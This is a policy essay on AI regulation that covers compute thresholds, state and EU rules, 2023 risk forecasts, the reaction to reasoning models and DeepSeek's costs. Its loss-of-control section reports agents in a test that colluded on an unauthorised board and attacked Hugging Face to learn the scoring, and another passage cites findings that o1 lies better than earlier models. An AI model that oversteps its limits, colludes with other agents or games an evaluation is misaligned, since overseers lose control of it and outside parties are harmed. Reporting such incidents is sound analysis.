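The burden of covering a harmless model by mistake depends on what the rules require of models above the compute threshold. Under Biden's order, a company had to answer questions, so the burden was very small. It is greater under the AI Act, which requires the company to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. However, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer can use evidence about what its model can do to try to show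 that the model does not pose a systemic risk despite its compute.

The filter argument does not help with a dangerous model that is below the threshold. Here too the EU has a second route, since the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk however little compute was used to train it. The criteria include how many people use the model and what tools it can operate, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). In principle this covers a model like R1. However, the Commission must first notice the model and gather evidence about it, probably after its release, so designation mostly loses the early warning that was the main reason for counting compute.

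American states have added a different test. The table compares their thresholds with the two from 2023.

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | How officials can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the government | Commerce Department could redefine it; revoked in 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Commission can amend it and designate or exempt models |
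| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10^26 and a training cost above $100 million | Safety duties and liability | A state agency could have reset the compute figure from 2027 |
| California's SB 53 (signed in 2025) | 10^26; more duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million | Public information about models and incident reports; a published safety framework for the larger companies | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |

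New York's RAISE Act also uses a $500 million revenue test. Revenue shows much better than compute whether a company can afford the paperwork, and a revenue threshold does not become easier to reach as chips get cheaper. But revenue does not measure danger, so a small company with a very capable model would avoid California's heavier duties, just as a small model avoids rules based on a compute threshold.

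### Whether to raise or lower the number

In 2023 Sam Altman told the Senate that a compute threshold might have to come down over time. Two years later, France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to ease the burden on local firms, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex. The French company Mistral was an obvious candidate for this relief. Epoch AI estimates that training its first large model took 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

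Heim and Koessler had foreseen reasons both to lower and to raise the compute threshold. Better methods let developers build dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. The reasons to raise it are that experience may show models just above it to be fairly harmless, and that cheaper chips let companies with less money to spend on compliance train models that exceed it.

The pressures to raise and to lower the threshold now conflict. Training R1 took about 3 × 10^24 operations and training the original GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, yet R1 is clearly the stronger model at mathematics and programming. Any threshold low enough to cover R1 would also cover GPT-4, so the EU has to either cover the weaker model or leave out the stronger one.

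For that reason, most of the recent advice is to keep compute thresholds but add other measures. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues recommended this, along with ensuring that officials can update the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) still supports using compute for initial screening, but recommends separate rules for computation during use. It suggests that a developer might match a model trained with 10^26 operations by training one with only 10^24 and letting it make many attempts at each answer. These figures are illustrative, but a hundredfold gap would make the threshold nearly useless for such a model.

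Two studies for the European Commission, both in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest how the EU could proceed. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed reviewing the compute threshold regularly and having developers give notice when they commit resources to a training run. The other study would identify the most capable models by combining their scores on a range of existing tests. That would classify R1 and GPT-4 correctly, but only after training. The two methods could be used together, with compute giving early notice and test scores determining which models keep the heavier duties.

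The EU would not need a new law to change its compute threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect developments such as better algorithms or hardware. In July 2025 it was preparing to brief national governments on its plans. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and enforcement would begin in August. The AI Act is therefore adaptable as drafted, but much less so in practice. The Commission has some reason to hesitate, since a company starting a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars wants to know which rules will apply when it finishes. A fixed timetable for reviews would give companies notice of changes and make it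 harder for the Commission to keep putting off the decision.

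## Whether the dangers named in 2023 have appeared

In 2023, people proposed licences, reports and compute thresholds to deal with dangers that were still mostly predictions. By late 2026 there was enough evidence to check many of them. That evidence shows how good the warnings were, but it cannot by itself show whether a policy was calibrated, since that depends on what officials could know in 2023.

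Some harms were already happening in 2023. Gary Marcus told the Senate about a chatbot that seemed to have contributed to a user's suicide, and about another that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment. Most of the policy proposals concerned dangers further ahead, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the clearest dates. In July 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) described short-term risks, such as bias and propaganda, as present or imminent, and placed medium-term risks, above all the misuse of biology, two to three years away. Its long-term risk was that people might lose control of highly autonomous systems.

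| Danger | Who named it in 2023 | When they expected it | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception and persuasion in elections | Altman, Marcus, several senators | The 2024 election | Early experiments on opinion; similar fears before 2020 had come to little |
| Mass unemployment | Senator Blumenthal | No agreed date | Estimates of which tasks AI could affect |
| Help with biological weapons | Amodei, Executive Order 14110 | Two to three years | Unpublished tests by Anthropic |
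| Cyberattack | Amodei, Marcus, the executive order | Two to three years, according to Amodei | Mostly suspicion |
| Loss of control | Altman, the pause letter, the Bletchley Declaration | No date | Theory and a few early tests |

### Elections

Altman told senators that one of his greatest concerns was models' ability to manipulate and persuade people one to one, with an election due the next year. Marcus expected chatbots to "clandestinely shape our opinions". In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Amy Klobuchar describes asking ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a Minnesota polling place. The tweet gave voters an invented address, 1234 Elm Street.

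AI fakes appeared in the 2024 elections, but they seem to have mattered much less than people had feared. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in a worldwide database kept by the magazine WIRED and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. For example, one California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI clone of it to speak to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that in each of the 39 deceptive cases, making a similar fake without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

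The most famous fake was a recorded phone call in January 2024, in which a clone of President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact reported that the man who made it spent 20 minutes and $1. The consultant who hired him faced 13 felony charges and a $6 million fine. A voice impersonator could have made the same recording, and rules against such calls had existed for years. The case supports Adam Thierer's argument that existing law can deal with many misuses of AI.

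The database, however, covers fakes that journalists can find in public and misses private conversations, which leave no public trace. Altman and Marcus were also worried about those conversations, and two sets of experiments published in 2026 tested that fear directly.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against skilled persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had weeks to prepare, but AI still moved people's opinions more, by about 13 points on a 100-point scale compared with about 8 for the debaters. In a separate test, AI persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to charity, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

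The models' advantage apparently came from how much they wrote. They produced about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Accuracy made little difference, because people mostly could not tell which claims were false. Most of the effect was temporary, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

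*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people who had come to it for something other than a political argument. The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, one version argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. This shifted support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, although a more sensitive scale detected a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted support by 21 points.

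One reason was that 40% of users in the stealth group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings for it. That explains only part of the gap. If those users were unaffected, the average effect on the others was about 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. A company could push harder, but its users might notice, as people did in May 2025 when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment.

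Altman was therefore right that models would become very persuasive, and probably wrong to expect much effect in 2024. Marcus's fear of hidden influence has little support so far, though one experiment on one policy cannot rule it out. There were already good reasons to doubt these fears in 2023. OpenAI had held back a model in 2019 partly because it might generate misinformation, and people had given similar warnings about AI fakes before the 2020 election. Kapoor and Narayanan had also argued that spreading a false story is harder than making one, and that AI does little to help spread it.

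The critics who thought the alarm about elections was exaggerated have the stronger argument. Their claim that the resulting laws were excessive is less convincing because, according to The American Prospect (2026), most state laws on political deepfakes only require campaigns to disclose that they used AI.

### Biological weapons

Amodei based his forecast about biology on a six-month study that Anthropic had done with biosecurity experts. They found that the models of 2023 could help with some of the difficult steps in causing biological harm, but only "incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated from this to a "substantial risk" that models would be able to fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years, unless developers added safeguards. Anthropic described the study to Congress only in outline and offered senators private briefings. Without its own testers, the government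 had few ways to check the claim.

The first published studies looked reassuring. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND reported that teams planning a mock attack did not produce significantly better plans with a chatbot than with the internet alone. The same month, OpenAI found that GPT-4 at most mildly improved people's accuracy on related tasks. As Anton Leicht points out, these results damaged the credibility of people who had warned of imminent danger. But they did not contradict Amodei, who had claimed only "nascent signs of risk" for the models of that time and whose forecast was about later ones.

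In May 2025, 22 months after his testimony, Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the safeguards were meant to make its models harder to use for catastrophic harm and harder to steal. Software checks users' requests and the model's answers, and blocks a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its systems. Because a model's weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, which gives the security staff a chance to notice.

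Anthropic's policy required these safeguards unless it could show that a model was far enough below a danger threshold. It could no longer show this confidently for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model needed the safeguards. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later.

This is moderately good evidence for Amodei's forecast, and the timing was close. But Anthropic made both the prediction and the judgement that partly confirmed it, and taking a precaution does not show that the danger is real. The forecast is also hard to refute because it applied only if there were no safeguards. The absence of a large AI-assisted attack could mean that the safeguards work or that the danger was small. Outside experts could help determine which by testing models with the safeguards switched off.

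Officials in 2023 could not have known when the risk would become serious, but they had a warning that estimated the timing, a reason for it and a way to test it. That was enough to justify paying for independent tests. It gave them less reason to restrict the models already on sale, since even Amodei thought the help those models gave was unreliable. The safeguards of 2025 do not prevent misuse of a capable model whose weights are already public, a risk he mentioned in his testimony.

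### Cyberattack

Amodei was much less certain about hacking, and only suspected that models might be misused there in the same way. At the May hearing, Marcus said he was frightened by Auto-GPT, a free program outside developers had built to let a language model write code and act on the internet by itself. He wanted an outside agency to check the security of such products before release.

The danger became most visible in hacking. In 2026 the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed the White House. The technology site Clubic reported in November that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by the middle of the month, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI.

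Attackers were still exploiting only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, roughly the same share as before. But if that share holds while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too, for example from about 700 among 50,000 to about 1,400 among 100,000.

However, part of the increase is good news, because a recorded flaw is one that somebody has found and disclosed. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses before criminals find them. The figures are consistent with attackers and defenders both working faster, but do not show that either side is winning.

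The evidence for the danger of AI-aided hacking was thin in 2023, so the people who warned of it deserve some credit for foresight but could not have justified a burdensome rule. Biden's order required companies to report what their tests had found about hacking, which was a sensible response to a suspicion. Reporting test results also suits a danger that depends on how well a model performs, since a test can reveal the ability before criminals use it.

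### Loss of control

Amodei admitted in 2023 that the long-term risks "might sound like science fiction". At the time, people used most AI systems only for conversation. By 2026 companies were widely using agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), often in large groups.

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

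The break-in was a failure of control, since nobody at OpenAI had asked for it, but it fell far short of human extinction. The agents were pursuing a narrow goal connected with their test, and METR's account does not suggest that they wanted lasting power or meant to hurt anyone. Still, the pause letter and the Bletchley Declaration had warned of systems that do not do what their makers intend, and this was a clear case of that, involving hundreds of agents and an outside victim.

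Developers are also finding it harder to show that their newest models are safe. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for dangerous abilities, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It now publishes a report on the risk of sabotage by each new model that is clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

These events count against people who dismissed loss of control as a distraction from real problems. They also show a gap in the remedies proposed in 2023. Altman and Marcus wanted models to pass tests before release, but the break-in happened during a test. Amodei's proposal would also have required tests at regular points during training, but even that would not have been enough without rules on how securely companies must contain the systems they are testing.

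### Fast models and a slow economy

Amodei also gave a simple model of the speed of progress in his testimony, estimating an AI system's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year.

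| Estimate | Chips | Speed | Algorithms | Growth in a year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 1.4 | 2 | About 6-fold | About 180-fold |
| High | 5 | 2 | 2 | 20-fold | 8,000-fold |

Excluding algorithms, this implies that training compute would grow roughly threefold to tenfold a year. Epoch AI's later estimate of about fivefold falls within that range. Rapid growth was therefore foreseeable in 2023, but the calculation does not show which abilities that growth would produce.

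Most forecasters were too cautious about those abilities. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with the results. He found that the general public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

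His own record was mixed. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. The largest miss he describes was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

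Todd's review starts in 2025, so it does not assess the 2023 warnings. Not every group of forecasters did badly. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were mostly close. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The exception was a test of hacking ability, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. This was the group's largest underestimate, and AI's hacking abilities later alarmed the White House.

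Jobs are the main case in which AI advanced quickly but the feared harm did not follow. Blumenthal called mass unemployment his "biggest nightmare" in 2023. Todd reports no large effect on employment or economic output by October 2026, which is what most forecasters had expected. Marcus had told Blumenthal that nobody knew whether the effect would take ten years or a hundred, and three years of data are not enough to tell.

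### Early warnings and false ones

Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro expected fears of generative AI to fade as people used it. This largely happened with election fakes, and perhaps with jobs so far, but people became more worried about hacking and autonomous agents as they gained experience with them. Following the advice to legislate only after harm occurs would have meant waiting until 2026 to start preparing for the Hugging Face break-in.

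The record also does not support the idea that governments should have stopped development in 2023. If Congress had required licences for models like GPT-4, the requirement would have burdened companies for about two years before Anthropic saw a need for stricter safeguards against biological misuse. This supports the staged plan proposed by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, which starts with tests and expertise and adds licences later if needed.

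By May 2025, a leading developer could no longer rule out that its model needed safeguards against helping people make weapons of mass destruction. That would have been a reasonable time for governments to move from asking about safeguards to requiring them, but the United States had cancelled its reporting requirement four months earlier.

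## Why the reasoning models of late 2024 drew little response

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and announced o3 on 20 December. Both were much better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming, which put OpenAI well past the point where the pause letter had wanted developers to stop, but this time governments did very little.

### Large gains on hard tests

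OpenAI trained o1 to write out a *chain of thought*, a long series of intermediate steps, before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained that this training made the model better at correcting its mistakes and trying another approach when one failed.

| Test | Earlier score | o1-preview | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13% (GPT-4o) | 57% | 97% |
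| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 56% (GPT-4o) | 78% | 88% |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | Rating of 808 (GPT-4o) | 1,258 | 2,727 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 4.4% (best model a year before) | – | About 72% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Under 2% (previous best) | – | 25% |
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | – | 13% | 76% to 88% |

Most of the o3 scores come from OpenAI's presentation, which the programmer Simon Willison covered in *Live blog* (Willison, 2024). The FrontierMath result comes from McKay's *OpenAI Unveils o3 Model Family*, and the software results come from the journalist Garrison Lovely. On AIME and GPQA, GPT-4o and o1-preview attempted each question 64 times, and OpenAI graded the most common answer. With a single attempt at each problem, o1-preview solved 45% of the AIME problems. On Codeforces, where ratings work like chess ratings,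 o1-preview rated higher than 62% of human competitors and GPT-4o higher than 11%.

There were reasons for caution about these numbers. o1 outscored the experts with PhDs whom OpenAI had recruited to answer the GPQA questions, but the company warned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in every respect. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned the test's core problems and could see most of them, with their solutions. On ARC-AGI, o3 cost between $17 and thousands of dollars per puzzle, while a person would solve one for $5 to $10.

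François Chollet, a well-informed sceptic who created ARC-AGI, said that o3 still failed a "fair number" of simple tasks. But even he called its abilities "new territory" that demanded serious scientific attention, according to Sharon Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*.

### A quiet winter

Neither model prompted a prominent open letter, international summit or executive order. France was already planning its February summit. The Biden administration announced its worldwide licensing rule for AI chips on 13 January, but officials could hardly have drafted a rule of that size in the three weeks since o3 was announced.

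Much of the press was reporting that AI progress had slowed. In November several news organisations reported that new models at OpenAI and Google were improving less than their developers had hoped. Sparks (2024), at Georgetown University's law school, wrote in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* that the era of explosive growth "may be coming to an end". On the day OpenAI announced o3, the Wall Street Journal published *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024), about delays to GPT-5. Advisor Perspectives (2024) published a column the same day predicting that progress would slow, "possibly to a crawl".

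These stories were mostly about the older method of training ever-larger models on more data, so they could be accurate even though o3 had improved through a different method. Few readers would have noticed the distinction. Fortune did cover o3 that day, as did SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024).

Some writers recognized that a slowdown in AI progress, real or perceived, could affect policy. Parmy Olson argued in a column printed in the Taipei Times (2024) that it would give regulators time to design better safeguards. Booth (2024) noted in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* that the apparent speed of progress after GPT-4 had prompted the pause letter, and asked whether an apparent slowdown would push safety off the agenda.

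Official bodies did pay some attention to the new models. The American and British safety institutes tested o1 before its full release on 5 December and shared their findings with OpenAI. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published on 18 December, reported that o1 performed largely on a par with the other models tested, except that it solved three cryptography challenges that none of the others could.

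| Test by the safety institutes | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hacking challenges (US) | 45% | 35% |
| Beginner-level hacking tasks (UK) | 36% | 46% |
| Improving an AI model, compared with the best human result (US) | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 50% | 67% |

The comparison models included o1-preview, which already used the new method, so the results may understate how much o1 improved on GPT-4o. The tested version of o1 also had trouble using software tools. Still, an official who read only the summary would have found little reason for alarm, which may help explain why o1 drew little response. That cannot explain why o3, a much stronger model, also drew little response.

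Yoshua Bengio warned about o3 in measured terms. The text of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) was finished on 5 December, too early to cover o3, so Bengio, who chaired the report, added a note before publication. He wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a reasoning test that he and many other experts had thought out of reach until recently. He wanted urgent research on what this meant for safety, but acknowledged that nobody yet had evidence of o3's real-world effects.

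Thirty countries had nominated members of the report's advisory panel, so their governments could easily have learned about o3. But the report was not meant to recommend policies. Bengio and his colleagues returned to reasoning models in October 2025, in the first short update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). They had started the updates because a yearly report could not keep pace with the field.

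### The veto of SB 1047

In September 2024, California had a strong AI safety bill ready for signature, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to shut down models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

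The legislature passed the bill on 28 August, two weeks before o1-preview came out, so the new model could influence only Governor Gavin Newsom's decision. The model gave the bill's supporters new evidence. Firstpost's *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons* (2024) reported that OpenAI had rated it a "medium" risk for helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the company's highest rating up to then. In its safety documentation, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the new abilities "could form the basis for dangerous applications".

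Bengio, who supported the bill, warned that such models could become better at cheating deliberately and discreetly. Business Insider reported his warning alongside a finding by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, that o1 was better at lying than OpenAI's earlier models. Supporters therefore had a finished proposal and a new event to attach it to, which is the combination Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs wait for.

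On 17 September, five days after o1-preview came out, Newsom told a technology conference that California dominated the industry and "I don't want to lose that". Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reported that he was also weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, 17 days after the release of o1-preview. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a law limited to the largest models could give people a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored how a model was used, and so applied strict rules to large models even for basic tasks. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted any law to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

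His message did not mention o1 or reasoning models. His warning that smaller models could also be dangerous resembled Dean Ball's warning about o1-mini, so someone involved may have been thinking of the new models. But critics of compute thresholds had made similar points before o1 came out. The argument also supports covering more models better than it supports covering none.

Newsom's concern for the industry and the pressure on his office are enough to explain the veto. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an intense campaign by technology companies to defeat the bill, whose opponents included Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi. Elon Musk and more than 125 people from the entertainment industry wanted Newsom to sign it. Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that such a decision could depend on how persuasive the last caller was. Thad Kousser, a political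 scientist, suggested to KQED that a governor who could not judge the technical claims might have found a veto safer.

Newsom vetoed the bill even though he wrote that AI's capabilities were growing "at an impressive pace". The reports of a slowdown cannot have caused the veto, because they came later, in November. The expert report he commissioned in the month of the veto shaped a narrower bill, SB 53, the following year.

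### Progress most people could not see

The best-known explanation for the wider lack of response is that AI was improving fastest at tasks few people do (Lovely, 2025, *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*). Hardly anyone asks a chatbot graduate-level physics questions, but many people had seen one fail to count the letters in "strawberry". Lovely feared that politicians and the public would ignore progress they could not see, leaving society unprepared for what followed.

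Jason Wei, who had worked on o1 at OpenAI, had noticed the same difficulty. On launch day he wrote that its strong test results did not necessarily translate into "something that a user can feel". Even as a scientist, he struggled to find questions he could grade that o1 got right and GPT-4o got wrong. Willison (2024) quoted him in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* and expected to keep using mostly GPT-4o and a rival model from Anthropic. When OpenAI showed people unlabelled answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o, they strongly preferred o1-preview's for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some ordinary writing tasks.

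The newsletter *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (Lovely, 2025) gives reasonably good evidence about the press. It reports that most large news sites did not mention o3 when it was announced, and that four major outlets ran headlines about a slowdown the next day. But it offers no evidence about what officials knew. Officials in two governments did not have to use a chatbot to learn of the improvement, because their governments employed people to test the models.

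Few people could try the new models. OpenAI limited o1-preview to paying ChatGPT subscribers and, at first, to outside developers who had spent at least $1,000 on its services. It advertised the full o1 as part of a new $200-a-month plan. Only safety researchers could apply to try o3. *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* (Willison, 2024) noted that universal access to the best models had lasted only a few months.

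OpenAI also hid o1's chain of thought and gave users a summary instead, so they could not see the reasoning that made the model new. OpenAI wanted to monitor the unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation, and it acknowledged that competition was another consideration.

Price was only part of the problem, however. In August 2025 Altman revealed that fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of subscribers to the standard paid plan had been using a reasoning model on a given day (quoted in Willison 2025). The other 93% of subscribers had already paid for access to these better models, so either they did not know which model to choose or they saw no benefit in waiting longer for an answer. The pause letter had also come within weeks of GPT-4's release, even though that model was at first mainly for paying ChatGPT users.

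### An election and an organised opposition

Americans voted on 5 November, less than eight weeks after o1-preview appeared, and o3 came a month before President Trump took office. The Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times Re* (2024) complained in October that Congress was "bogged down in election-year politicking". The group was arguing for state legislation, so it had a reason to describe Congress as stuck, but few people would have disagreed with that description.

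The Commerce Department's unfinished rule on quarterly reports is a more specific sign of the election's effect. By November, Booth was writing that Trump was likely to repeal the order the rule depended on, so officials had little reason to hurry. A surprise in December 2023 might have led them to finish such a rule, but one finished in December 2024 would probably have lasted only a few weeks.

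The US election explains much less about the muted response in other countries. Britain had held its general election in July 2024 and had a new government with a large majority. The US election also explains little about Congress, which had not passed a general AI law in 2023 either, when there was no national election and ChatGPT was still a novelty.

Organised opposition had also grown since 2023, as Public Citizen's count of lobbyists suggests, and Anton Leicht thinks safety advocates had lost some of their credibility. The campaign against SB 1047 shows how effective well-funded opposition could be. But while opposition can help explain why a bill fails, it explains less well why nobody proposes one, or why nobody publishes an open letter, which doesn't need majority support.

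There is less evidence of fatigue. Bengio, the actors' union and many AI researchers campaigned hard for SB 1047, so not everyone who wanted regulation had given up or lost interest. The public may have tired of warnings, but showing that would take surveys from before and after the new models, since the lobbying figures don't measure public opinion.

### One release after another

ChatGPT was unlike anything most people had used. GPT-4 came out 33 months after GPT-3, long enough for the improvement to be obvious. OpenAI announced o3 only 14 weeks after releasing o1-preview, and by then Google and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek had shown their own reasoning models.

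The o3 announcement also competed for attention with many others. Breunig (2024), in *The new 'line go up' in AI*, wrote that December made the previous 11 months look like "a quiet build up". Meta and Microsoft both released capable small models that month. OpenAI made announcements on 12 consecutive working days, including the release of its video generator, Sora, and announced o3 on the last day, the Friday before Christmas. Willison (2025), in *Weeknotes*, counted at least two other important stories about language models before New Year.

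Frequent, smaller steps could plausibly reduce surprise even if they add up to faster progress, but releases came just as quickly in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 surprised almost everyone. If smaller steps do reduce surprise, a political system that responds mainly to shocks has a serious weakness, because a country could cross a dangerous threshold without any single release seeming remarkable.

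### The comparison with R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a month after the o3 announcement. R1 used a method similar to o1's and did about as well on many of the same tests. Within days, American politicians were arguing about what it meant for the country's chip export controls. The difference in reactions is informative because o1 and R1 were similar and came out close together.

| | o1-preview | o3 as announced | R1 |
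|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 September 2024 | 20 December 2024 | 20 January 2025 |
| Ability | Well above earlier models at mathematics | Well above o1 | Roughly level with o1 |
| Who could use it | Paying subscribers and some developers | Selected safety researchers | Anyone, free |
| Chain of thought | Summary only | No public access | Shown in full |
| Weights | Secret | Secret | Free to download |
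| Developer's country | United States | United States | China |
| Political reaction | Little | Little | Strong within days |

The size of the reaction did not depend on how capable the model was. If it had, o3 would have drawn the larger reaction, although some people may reasonably have discounted its test scores because they could not try the model.

The reaction to R1 is also evidence against several of the other explanations, at least as complete ones. Politicians reacted even though R1's gains were in mathematics and programming, which most people need no more from a Chinese chatbot than from an American one, and even though it followed the same busy year of releases. R1 also came out on the day of Trump's inauguration, when many government posts were empty, so a change of government does not prevent a quick reaction. It could still change what a government reacts to, because the new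 administration was much more interested in competing with China than in regulating American companies.

The comparison cannot separate the effects of R1's other features, because they arrived together. R1 was free and downloadable, it showed users its reasoning, and it was Chinese. DeepSeek had also reported a very low training cost for R1's base model. Nvidia's share price fell sharply a week after the release, and some politicians may have been reacting more to the stock market than to the model.

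Some less famous releases help narrow down the explanation. DeepSeek's November 2024 preview of R1 displayed its reasoning and was free up to a daily limit. Alibaba's QwQ was also Chinese, and anyone could download it. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking showed its reasoning and was free to try on a website for developers. On Christmas Day, Willison (2024) thought DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, looked "very significant". A week later he asked whether the best openly available model had been trained in China for less than $6 million.

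None of these models caused a political argument as large as the one over R1, so neither Chinese origin, free access nor visible reasoning was enough by itself. But the models were weaker than R1 or harder for the public to find, so they do not show which feature mattered most. OpenAI gave free users a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, at the end of January 2025, and that drew little reaction from Washington either. By then R1 had already made free reasoning models familiar, so this is only weak evidence that China's involvement was essential.

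Free access and visible reasoning can explain why so many people noticed R1, but not why politicians in Washington then talked about chips instead of safety tests. R1's Chinese origin can explain that focus, and the export controls gave politicians an existing policy to defend, tighten or attack. After o1 and o3, the available proposals were SB 1047, which Newsom did not want, and a reporting rule that the next president was likely to cancel.

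## DeepSeek and the dispute over chip export controls

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gave the cost figure that alarmed investors and politicians a month later, in late January 2025. DeepSeek published the report at the end of December with V3, the model on which R1 was built, and released R1 on 20 January. Nvidia's share price collapsed on 27 January, after DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States.

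### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The H800 was a version of Nvidia's leading chip, the H100, made for China. Nvidia had slowed the connections between chips to stay within the American export limits of the time. DeepSeek reported how many hours its chips had run and assumed that each chip cost $2 an hour to rent.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
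|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total is believable. It amounts to about 57 days with all 2,048 chips running. V3 needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which would cost $4.6 million at the earlier estimate of $140 million for 10^26 operations.

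DeepSeek's cost figure covers only the final training run of V3. DeepSeek said it had left out earlier research and the experiments it ran to compare designs. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of the chips, which would have been about $61 million at $30,000 each. Turning V3 into R1 took further training, which DeepSeek later said cost $294,000.

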